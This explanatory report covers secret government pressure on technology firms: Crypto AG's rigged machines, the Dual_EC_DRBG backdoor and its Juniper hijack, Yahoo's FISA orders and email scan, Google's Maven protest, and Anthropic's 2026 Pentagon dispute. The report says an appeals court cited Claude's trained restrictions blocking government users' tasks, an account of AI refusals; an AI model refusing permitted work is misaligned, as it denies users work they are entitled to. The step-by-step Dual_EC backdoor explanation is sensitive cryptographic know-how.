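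On June 12, 1970, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became equal owners of Crypto AG. They paid about $5.75 million, and as owners they no longer had to ask the company for anything. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else. Its secret owners required that the weakness in the rigged versions be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if a customer found it anyway. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had installed at the company, flew to Buenos Aires. He said that the NSA had probably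 cracked an old speech scrambler but that the main product was "unbreakable", and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

Crypto's engineers were harder to fool. One of them, Peter Frutiger, worked out what was going on and apparently fixed the machines of Syrian customers without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and in 1977 the chief executive fired him. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet. When Crypto hired the electrical engineer Mengia Caflisch in 1978, NSA officials worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, soon found that they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of coded text with the original. She later designed a strong algorithm, and 50 machines containing it were built before managers noticed. The company sold those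 machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

A company that hides a weakness in a product still needs good engineers to build the rest of it, and they are likely to find the weakness. The agencies recruited Widman in 1979 largely to solve this problem, because his reputation would discourage the research staff from arguing.

### The salesman and the Swiss inquiry

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, in Tehran. He knew nothing about the company's owners or the rigged machines. Iran held him for nine months and released him after Crypto paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. The CIA refused to contribute, citing the US policy against paying ransoms. Buehler later told journalists that Iran seemed to know more about his employer than he did, and in 1994 he appeared on a television program that also featured Frutiger in disguise. Crypto's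 chief executive denied on air charges he knew were true. The company called later reports of a deal with the NSA "pure invention", according to the BBC's *How NSA and GCHQ spied on the Cold War world*.

At least half a dozen countries canceled or suspended their contracts, though Iran started buying again almost at once. The Germans decided that the risk of exposure was too high and in September 1993 agreed to sell their half to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold the remaining assets.

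After the 2020 disclosure, the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated what Switzerland had known. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) concluded that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service used this knowledge to read other countries' messages, later with American consent. The committee therefore held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did. Swiss law allowed the cooperation, but the committee objected that the service had hidden it from every defense minister until 2019.

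Much of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to the secret arrangement. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought Crypto's name and international business in 2018, and said he hadn't known who the sellers were. The Swiss government suspended the new firm's general export license in December 2019, then put off deciding on its individual applications. The firm had to lay off 83 of its 85 staff, according to Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm* reported that prosecutors later dropped the criminal case because Crypto had broken no law in applying for its export licenses.

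### What the access was worth

The intelligence was extremely valuable. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded and, according to Gizmodo, about 90 percent of those that West German intelligence decoded. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages. Inman said the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time. The CIA history estimates that the NSA could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages in the 1980s; without the rigged machines, the figure would probably have been in single digits. Inman said he had no qualms about the operation. The historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring call it one of the most successful of its kind in the Cold War.

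One can reasonably argue that this justified the deception. The customers were governments, several of them hostile or brutal, and spying on foreign governments is what intelligence agencies are for. No American court order could have reached a Swiss manufacturer. Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss committee, called the access a service to his country, according to Swissinfo.

But the access had limits, which get little attention in the agencies' histories. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The Germans were appalled that the Americans also sold rigged versions to allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Swiss learned to exploit the weakness too. Another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to Switzerland's own federal government, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

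This history is better evidence for why a government would ask for secret changes than for why a company should agree to them. Crypto did benefit for a while, as its sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, helped by the NSA's electronic designs. By the mid-1990s, however, it would have gone out of business without American money, and its employees' safety abroad depended on customers not finding out about the changes.

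### RSA and a predictable random number generator

Crypto's customers were mostly foreign governments. RSA, an American security company, sold a software toolkit called BSAFE that other companies built into ordinary commercial products. Until 2013, BSAFE's default source of random numbers was a method called Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had promoted this method, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, adopted it in 2006.

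Encryption keys have to be random so that nobody can guess them. Software typically keeps a secret number, called the internal state, and uses it to compute a stream of random-looking output. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the output that follows.

Dual_EC_DRBG does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point to itself a huge number of times is easy for a computer. Working backwards, from the result to the number of times, is not feasible. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator works as follows:

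1. It starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It adds *P* to itself *s* times and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new *s*.
3. It adds *Q* to itself *s* times, using the new *s*. It takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, drops 16 of its 256 bits, and outputs the rest.
4. It returns to step 2 for the next block.

Suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and made *P* equal to *d* times *Q*. After seeing one block of output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. One of the candidates is the point from step 3, which is *s* times *Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s* times *P*, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate is right. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces, including keys.

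Some number *d* connects any two such points, so the output can't show whether anyone knows *d*. Outsiders could settle that only by learning how the points were chosen, and the NSA, which supplied them, gave no account they could check. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the problem publicly in 2007.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had created a flawed random number generator as a back door. NIST advised against using the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that month and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. In December 2013 Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to SC Magazine, the contract made the NSA's formula the default in RSA's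 BSAFE software. The sum was more than a third of the previous year's revenue for the division that sold BSAFE (IBTimes UK, *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*).

The report of the contract rests on two anonymous sources, and nobody has published the contract itself. In a statement that GeekWire printed, RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its product. That wording does not rule out a contract for a generator that RSA believed was sound. RSA also said it chose the generator in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in developing encryption. This may well be true, but it does not explain why RSA kept the generator as the default for six years after the 2007 warning. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, pointed out that RSA changed the default only after NIST acted. Like the carriers that accepted letters about legal opinions they had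 never read, RSA relied on the agency's standing. It could have asked how the NSA chose the points, or generated its own.

At least nine speakers, including a Google engineer, withdrew from RSA's 2014 conference in San Francisco, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). The boycott was small for an event that normally drew more than 20,000 people, but RSA's chairman, Arthur Coviello, used his opening speech to defend the company.

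### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that ran some of its firewalls. ScreenOS used Dual_EC_DRBG with a point *Q* that Juniper said it had generated itself. In 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q*. Anyone who knew the *d* matching the new *Q* could then decrypt traffic that customers believed the firewall was protecting.

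Juniper had meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. Stephen Checkoway and other cryptographers who reverse-engineered the software found that a programming error skipped that step. The generator's design already allowed for a secret key, so the intruder only had to change who held it. Juniper's customers included US government agencies, so a design that the NSA had promoted exposed American networks to somebody else. Nobody has publicly proved who the intruder was.

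This is the strongest practical argument against agreeing to build in a hidden weakness, even for an agency the company trusts. An agency that promises to use the weakness responsibly still cannot promise that nobody else will find it or take it over.

### Suspicion without a back door

The NSA also supplied the numbers behind some of the world's most widely used encryption, but in that case the suspicion turned out to be wrong. In 2000 NIST published a set of standard elliptic curves, each generated by a fixed procedure from an arbitrary number called a "seed". These curves are separate from the points in Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA provided the seeds "with no explanation or justification" (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

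A fixed procedure is little protection if someone can try enough seeds. An agency that knew of a secret weakness in a few curves could try seeds until one gave a weak curve. People took this possibility more seriously after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, "not without reason" according to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026). Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have made the seeds, remembered deriving them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023, and nobody ever found a phrase that worked.

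In October 2026 Anthropic, one of two labs that the NSA reportedly asked that year to pause cryptography research, announced how the seeds were generated. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the solution, confirmed it with his own version of the program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The best-known method for planting a weakness would have needed about 2<sup>70</sup> possible seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years, it would have had only about 2<sup>30</sup>, roughly a billion. About half of the valid seeds the program produced never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why.

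Most specialists had trusted the curves despite the speculation, but Valsorda thinks it damaged public confidence in sound encryption. The NSA could have prevented most of the speculation by publishing the program's name and the start times in 2000, which would have let anyone check where the seeds came from.

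## Yahoo, PRISM and the cost of secret orders

When a company turns down an informal request, the government sometimes comes back with legal process. Yahoo, then one of the world's largest email providers, received secret orders at least twice. It fought the first set in court from 2007 and lost, and in 2015 it obeyed another without a challenge. Having a legal order did little to protect its reputation either time.

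### Yahoo in the secret court

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor to Section 702 of FISA. Like Section 702, it let the government issue directives to communications companies, but the targets abroad could include Americans. The Act expired in February 2008, and Section 702 replaced it that July.

Yahoo received its directives on November 8, 2007, and objected in writing. The government asked the FISA court to compel it to comply, and five months of litigation followed. Yahoo mainly argued that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, required a warrant before the government could read Americans' email, even if those Americans were abroad. The Supreme Court had never recognized an exception for foreign intelligence. Even if one existed, Yahoo argued, these searches were unreasonable because no judge reviewed the targets in advance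 and the government did not have to show that a target was using the account it wanted to search. Yahoo also objected that officials had certified the surveillance before they knew whom they would target.

The government replied that its interest was compelling and that the Attorney General would approve any American target. It also argued that Yahoo had no standing to defend its customers' rights. Yahoo's lawyers later pointed out in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that if the government had won on standing, nobody could have challenged such orders until prosecutors used the results against a criminal defendant.

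On April 25, 2008, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Yahoo had standing but rejected its other arguments and ordered it to comply. Yahoo's lawyers could not look at the 98-page opinion until April 29, and they could not take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded to know that same day whether Yahoo would obey. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime.

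In the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, officials asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if it lost its request to suspend the order and still refused to comply for more than 24 hours. The first four weeks would have cost about $26 million and the next four about $420 million. In *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply*, Yost (2014) reported for the Associated Press that the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, told the court in a declaration that delay "could cause great harm to the United States", because terrorists used Yahoo and only Yahoo had their messages. Yahoo's lawyers could not see the declaration at the time. The court refused to suspend the order on May 9, and Yahoo began complying on May 12, so it never paid a fine. The Justice Department later defended its motion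 as a way to enforce a lawful court order, according to the NZ Herald.

Three appeal judges upheld the order on August 22, 2008. Courts already excused the government from getting a warrant when it had a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would get in the way, as with drug tests for railroad workers. Chief Judge Selya (2008) held in *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B* that surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad also qualified, because the government could lose the information while waiting for a warrant.

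A search without a warrant must still be reasonable, so Selya weighed national security against the protections for Americans. The government had rules for choosing targets and for limiting what it did with other people's messages, and the Attorney General had to find probable cause that an American target was an agent of a foreign power. Selya thought these protections were enough. He stressed that he was ruling only on the law as the government had applied it to Yahoo, and was not endorsing "broad-based, indiscriminate executive power".

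The second step depended on how well the protections worked, and Yahoo had no way to test them. The government had described them in classified filings, including an earlier FISA court decision on the same procedures, that Yahoo could not read. When Yahoo pointed out that some of the accounts on the government's first list had closed or never existed, Selya answered that targeting nonexistent accounts harmed nobody and that the closed ones might well have belonged to real targets. He also accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans, noting that there was no evidence to the contrary, though Yahoo probably had no way to find any.

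Yahoo's fight led Congress to write the right to challenge directives into Section 702. But after Yahoo lost, officials used documents from the case, with the court's permission, to persuade other technology companies to hand over data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, which cites the *Washington Post*. A company deciding whether to fight has to consider that a loss will make it harder for others to refuse.

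### PRISM and "direct access"

On June 6, 2013, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. In one, the agency described a program called PRISM as "collection directly from the servers" of nine American services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. Many readers concluded that the NSA could log in to these companies' systems and browse their data.

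The companies quickly denied it, several of them saying in nearly the same words that the government had no "direct access" to their servers. Google's chief executive, Larry Page, added that his company had never heard of a program called PRISM. Both statements appear to have been true. PRISM was the NSA's own name for one kind of collection under Section 702. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, explained that the government sends a company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over the messages sent to or from that address. Yahoo's court papers, released that September, were "perhaps the clearest corroboration yet" of the companies' account, according to The New York Times' *Government's Threat of Daily Fine for Yahoo Shows Aggressive Push for Data*.

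In June 2013, though, the public had good reasons to doubt the denials. Denying direct access did not rule out indirect access, which these companies were giving. Verizon had issued a similarly narrow denial in 2006. Gag orders also prevented the companies from explaining what they did do. Yahoo could have shown that it had fought the program for months and given in only under threat of ruinous fines, but its case was secret. The FISA appeals court had published a censored opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo, and the company's lawyers had expected to wait 25 years before they could tell anyone about the case.

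On June 14, 2013, eight days after the first PRISM stories, Yahoo asked the FISA court to publish its decision and other records. The government soon agreed that Yahoo could identify itself, but the main release, of more than 1,500 pages, came only on September 11, 2014. More papers from the lower court followed in spring 2016, after the judge had questioned the government's proposed redactions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo had received the directives eight and a half years earlier.

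In October 2013 another leak weakened the denials. Under a program called Muscular, the NSA and its British counterpart were intercepting Yahoo's and Google's traffic as it moved between the companies' data centers abroad. The companies had not agreed to this, so even an honest denial did not show that users' messages were safe.

Anne Neuberger, appointed the NSA's first chief risk officer soon after the leaks, writes in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that the agency faced a loss of public trust as well as a policy disagreement. In her view, officials should ask whether an operation is wise as well as lawful, because legislation lags behind technology.

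### Counting orders, and counting losses

The companies' first remedy was to publish transparency reports, periodic counts of the government demands they received. Google had done so since 2010. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple started in 2013, and Verizon and AT&T followed in early 2014. The reports left out the most controversial category, FISA orders, because the government treated their number as classified. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the FISA court for permission to publish it, and in January 2014 they settled with the government.

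Under the settlement, a company could report national security letters and FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or give one combined total in bands of 250. Companies had to wait six months before publishing FISA figures. Congress added narrower bands in 2015. The first reports supported the companies. Yahoo reported that the government had sought the contents of between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts under FISA in the first half of 2013, and Google reported between 9,000 and 9,999. Each company had hundreds of millions of users. But these figures leave out everyone who exchanged messages with a target, and they appeared eight months after the slides, when most people had already formed an opinion.

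Bands hide small numbers almost completely, since a company that reports "0 to 249" may have received one order or two hundred. Twitter sued in October 2014 to publish exact figures, including zeros for the kinds of order it had never received, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to do so. The government won in the trial court in 2020, after giving the judge classified evidence about the harm that precise figures could do, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, more than nine years after Twitter filed it.

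The companies had more success with engineering. By the end of March 2014, Yahoo had encrypted all traffic between its data centers. Alex Stamos, Yahoo's new chief information security officer, announced the change. Google and Microsoft did similar work. Encryption made tapping the cables much less useful, but it gave the agencies more reason to go to the companies, which could still read the mail.

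Forecasts of lost foreign sales varied widely. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud-computing firms would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at Forrester Research thought the loss to the wider industry could reach $180 billion. Nobody can check these figures directly, since nobody knows what the firms would otherwise have sold. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. Forrester later cut its estimate, but the think tank said in 2015 that losses would probably exceed $35 billion. Some customers did leave, including the German government, which announced in June 2014 that it would end a network contract with Verizon, citing concerns about surveillance. The evidence fits losses in particular markets much better than the collapse some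 people predicted.

The legal damage in Europe lasted longer. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could get it. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in his case, ending the agreement under which more than 4,000 companies moved personal data to the United States. In July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, the court struck down Safe Harbor's replacement, Privacy Shield. It found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners as EU law requires, and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it in court. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data to the United States.

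The European judges objected to American law itself, so an American company could not satisfy them by proving it had obeyed that law. A third transfer agreement took effect in July 2023, after the US government promised new limits and a new court for complaints, which no company could have promised.

### The scan of 2015

In spring 2015 Yahoo began searching every email that arrived for its hundreds of millions of users. Reuters revealed this on October 4, 2016, in a story that Fortune also ran as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). Two former employees and a third person who knew about the events, all anonymous, said that Yahoo's legal team had received a classified demand. They said the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives had decided to obey it, partly because they expected to lose in court. The executives had some reason to expect this, since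 Yahoo had lost in 2008, before Mayer joined the company in 2012.

According to these sources, Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, left out the security team and asked Yahoo's email engineers to write a program that would pick out messages containing a particular string of characters and store them for remote retrieval. The security team found the program within weeks, in May, and thought hackers had broken in. When Stamos learned that Mayer had authorized it, he resigned. He told his staff that the decision had hurt users' security and that, because of a programming flaw, hackers could have read the stored emails. He joined Facebook in June without saying publicly why he had left Yahoo. At least one other member of the security staff quit over the program, according to Central Maine.

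Cluley recounts in *Spy program could have given hacker access to all Yahoo email* that an anonymous former employee also claimed the security team's report of the suspicious code had vanished from Yahoo's internal tracker. The claim comes from that one person alone, who only assumed that somebody had deleted the report.

The *New York Times* gave a milder account a day after Reuters (Stanford Law School carries a summary). Its sources, who included government officials, said that a FISA court judge had issued an individualized order, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam and child pornography to look for a digital "signature" used by a state-sponsored terrorist organization. The blog emptywheel's *More Thoughts on the Yahoo Scan* (2016) points out that the two accounts relied on different sources. Former employees had a reason to stress the danger to users, while officials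 had a reason to stress how narrow the order was. Both accounts say that Yahoo searched incoming mail for a pattern under a secret legal demand.

It is unclear whether Yahoo could have won. Some FISA specialists told Reuters that it could have challenged both the breadth of the search and the demand that it write special software. Apple made a similar argument the next year, when it refused to help the FBI break into an iPhone. Others thought nothing stopped the court from ordering a search for a term instead of an account. Robert Litt, the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, argued that computerized scanning of the kind that catches viruses should not require a warrant. Orin Kerr, a former prosecutor and surveillance law expert, told Reuters that much of the government's broader argument was "unrecognizable" under the Fourth Amendment (Fortune, *Yahoo Email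 Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy*, 2016). Outsiders could not settle the question without reading the order. Congress had told the government in 2015 to declassify significant FISA court opinions, but according to EFF, the Justice Department argued that this applied only to opinions issued after June of that year, and the scanning had started in April.

Yahoo's public response made matters worse. It called the Reuters story "misleading" and said the scanning described there "does not exist on our systems", but would not say whether it ever had. Fortune's *Yahoo, ACLU Press U.S. to Disclose Secret Surveillance Orders* (2016) reports that on October 19 Bell asked the Director of National Intelligence to confirm and declassify the order, complaining that Yahoo could not respond in detail. When asked about a similar request, Google said its answer would be "no way".

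Mayer opened Yahoo's transparency report by promising to fight for users' trust. In *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the report left out the scan. Under the rules on bands, however, Yahoo could have included it only as part of a range, so an order covering everybody's incoming mail would look the same as one covering a single account.

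How much the story hurt Yahoo is difficult to measure. Two weeks earlier, the company had admitted that hackers had stolen data from 500 million accounts, and Verizon cut its offer for Yahoo's main business by $350 million in February 2017 because of the data breaches. Yahoo may well have acted legally in 2015, but its users could not see any order and could judge the company only by leaks and a carefully worded denial.

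The flaw that Stamos described was a separate harm from the scanning, and Yahoo could probably have avoided it while still obeying the order. The email engineers had to know about the program to write it, so the secrecy rules evidently allowed Yahoo to tell some technical staff. If Stamos or one of his staff had checked the code before it ran, they could have caught the flaw that put users' stored mail at risk. Stamos might still have resigned, since he also objected to the scanning on ethical grounds.

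## Staff protest and refusal: Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026

Alex Stamos left Yahoo quietly in 2015, and the public learned why more than a year later. In 2018, thousands of Google employees openly objected to military work, early enough to change the company's decision. Google was doing that work under a contract, so it never faced an informal request like the ones the phone companies received. In 2026, however, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand something that no law required Anthropic to provide, and it punished the company for refusing.

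### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google was developing some of that AI. Many employees heard about Google's work on an internal mailing list, and the technology site Gizmodo made it public in March 2018 (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

Employees then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a public policy against military work. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Silicon Republic, *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*, 2018) and rejected the idea that the company could "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology (Common Dreams, 2018).

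By mid-May nearly 4,000 people had signed the petition against Project Maven and about a dozen had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of those who left said they were "less and less impressed" with how the company listened to people's concerns, so Google lost staff over how it handled the objections as well as over the contract itself.

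On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. An email to the signers that afternoon said Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google kept the existing contract, which ran until 2019 according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. Later in June 2018, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

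If the protesters wanted to keep AI out of drone targeting, they failed, because the Pentagon continued Maven after losing Google as a supplier. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, built the main Maven system, and in September 2026 Defense One ran a headline describing Maven as becoming the Pentagon's "everything app".

The protests had more effect on Google, which stayed wary of defense work for several years. They may also have influenced the Pentagon. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former chief risk officer, writes for CNAS that officials went on a "listening tour" after Google pulled out, and that the tour led to the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI. There is no public sign that the government punished Google for leaving.

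Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the language on weapons and surveillance from its public website (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

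### Two limits and an ultimatum

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, based mostly on undisputed evidence. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

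Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

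On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

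At this point the request to Anthropic was still informal. Hegseth had openly threatened to use two powers but had used neither, and Anthropic could have refused without breaking the law. The threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched.

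The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic a hostile party in his memo justifying the designation.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company told the court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood. Qwest's former chief executive had claimed that the NSA quietly withheld contracts after he turned the agency down in 2001, but nobody could prove it. Anthropic could easily show that it was being punished, because the President and the Defense Secretary announced it on social media.

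### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, which comes from a 2010 law, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

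Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. On the First Amendment, she asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and then whether the government would have done the same without it. The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

She did not believe this. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was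 no riskier than other "black box" AI.

Lin also held that Anthropic's explanations of its limits were speech, even during contract talks. This matters for any lab under pressure because the test in *Vullo* protects only speech. Under Lin's reasoning, a company that explains its refusal in public has a stronger claim than one that says no in a private meeting. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

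The appeals court was more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

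Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

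The majority read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk.

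The difference in wording between the two laws explains part of the split, but the judges also read the evidence differently, including the evidence about refusals. In the case the government kept citing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals judges were more troubled by the technology itself. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry about any AI model, including those from the companies the Pentagon hired instead, so it is a better reason to test models carefully than to single out one supplier.

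On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

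As long as the two courts disagree, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but other agencies can use Claude. Defense contractors can also use it, except in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained when the courts first split in April.

The ban seems to have had exceptions even inside the Pentagon. Lin's order cites April news reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model suited to cybersecurity work. That month senior White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Refusing one request did not end the company's dealings with the government or protect it from the next demand.

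### Staff and customers at the other companies

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, yet it accepted "all lawful use". Customers organized boycotts of ChatGPT, many OpenAI employees objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The downloads show that ordinary users noticed the difference between the two companies, though they are weak evidence of lasting loyalty.

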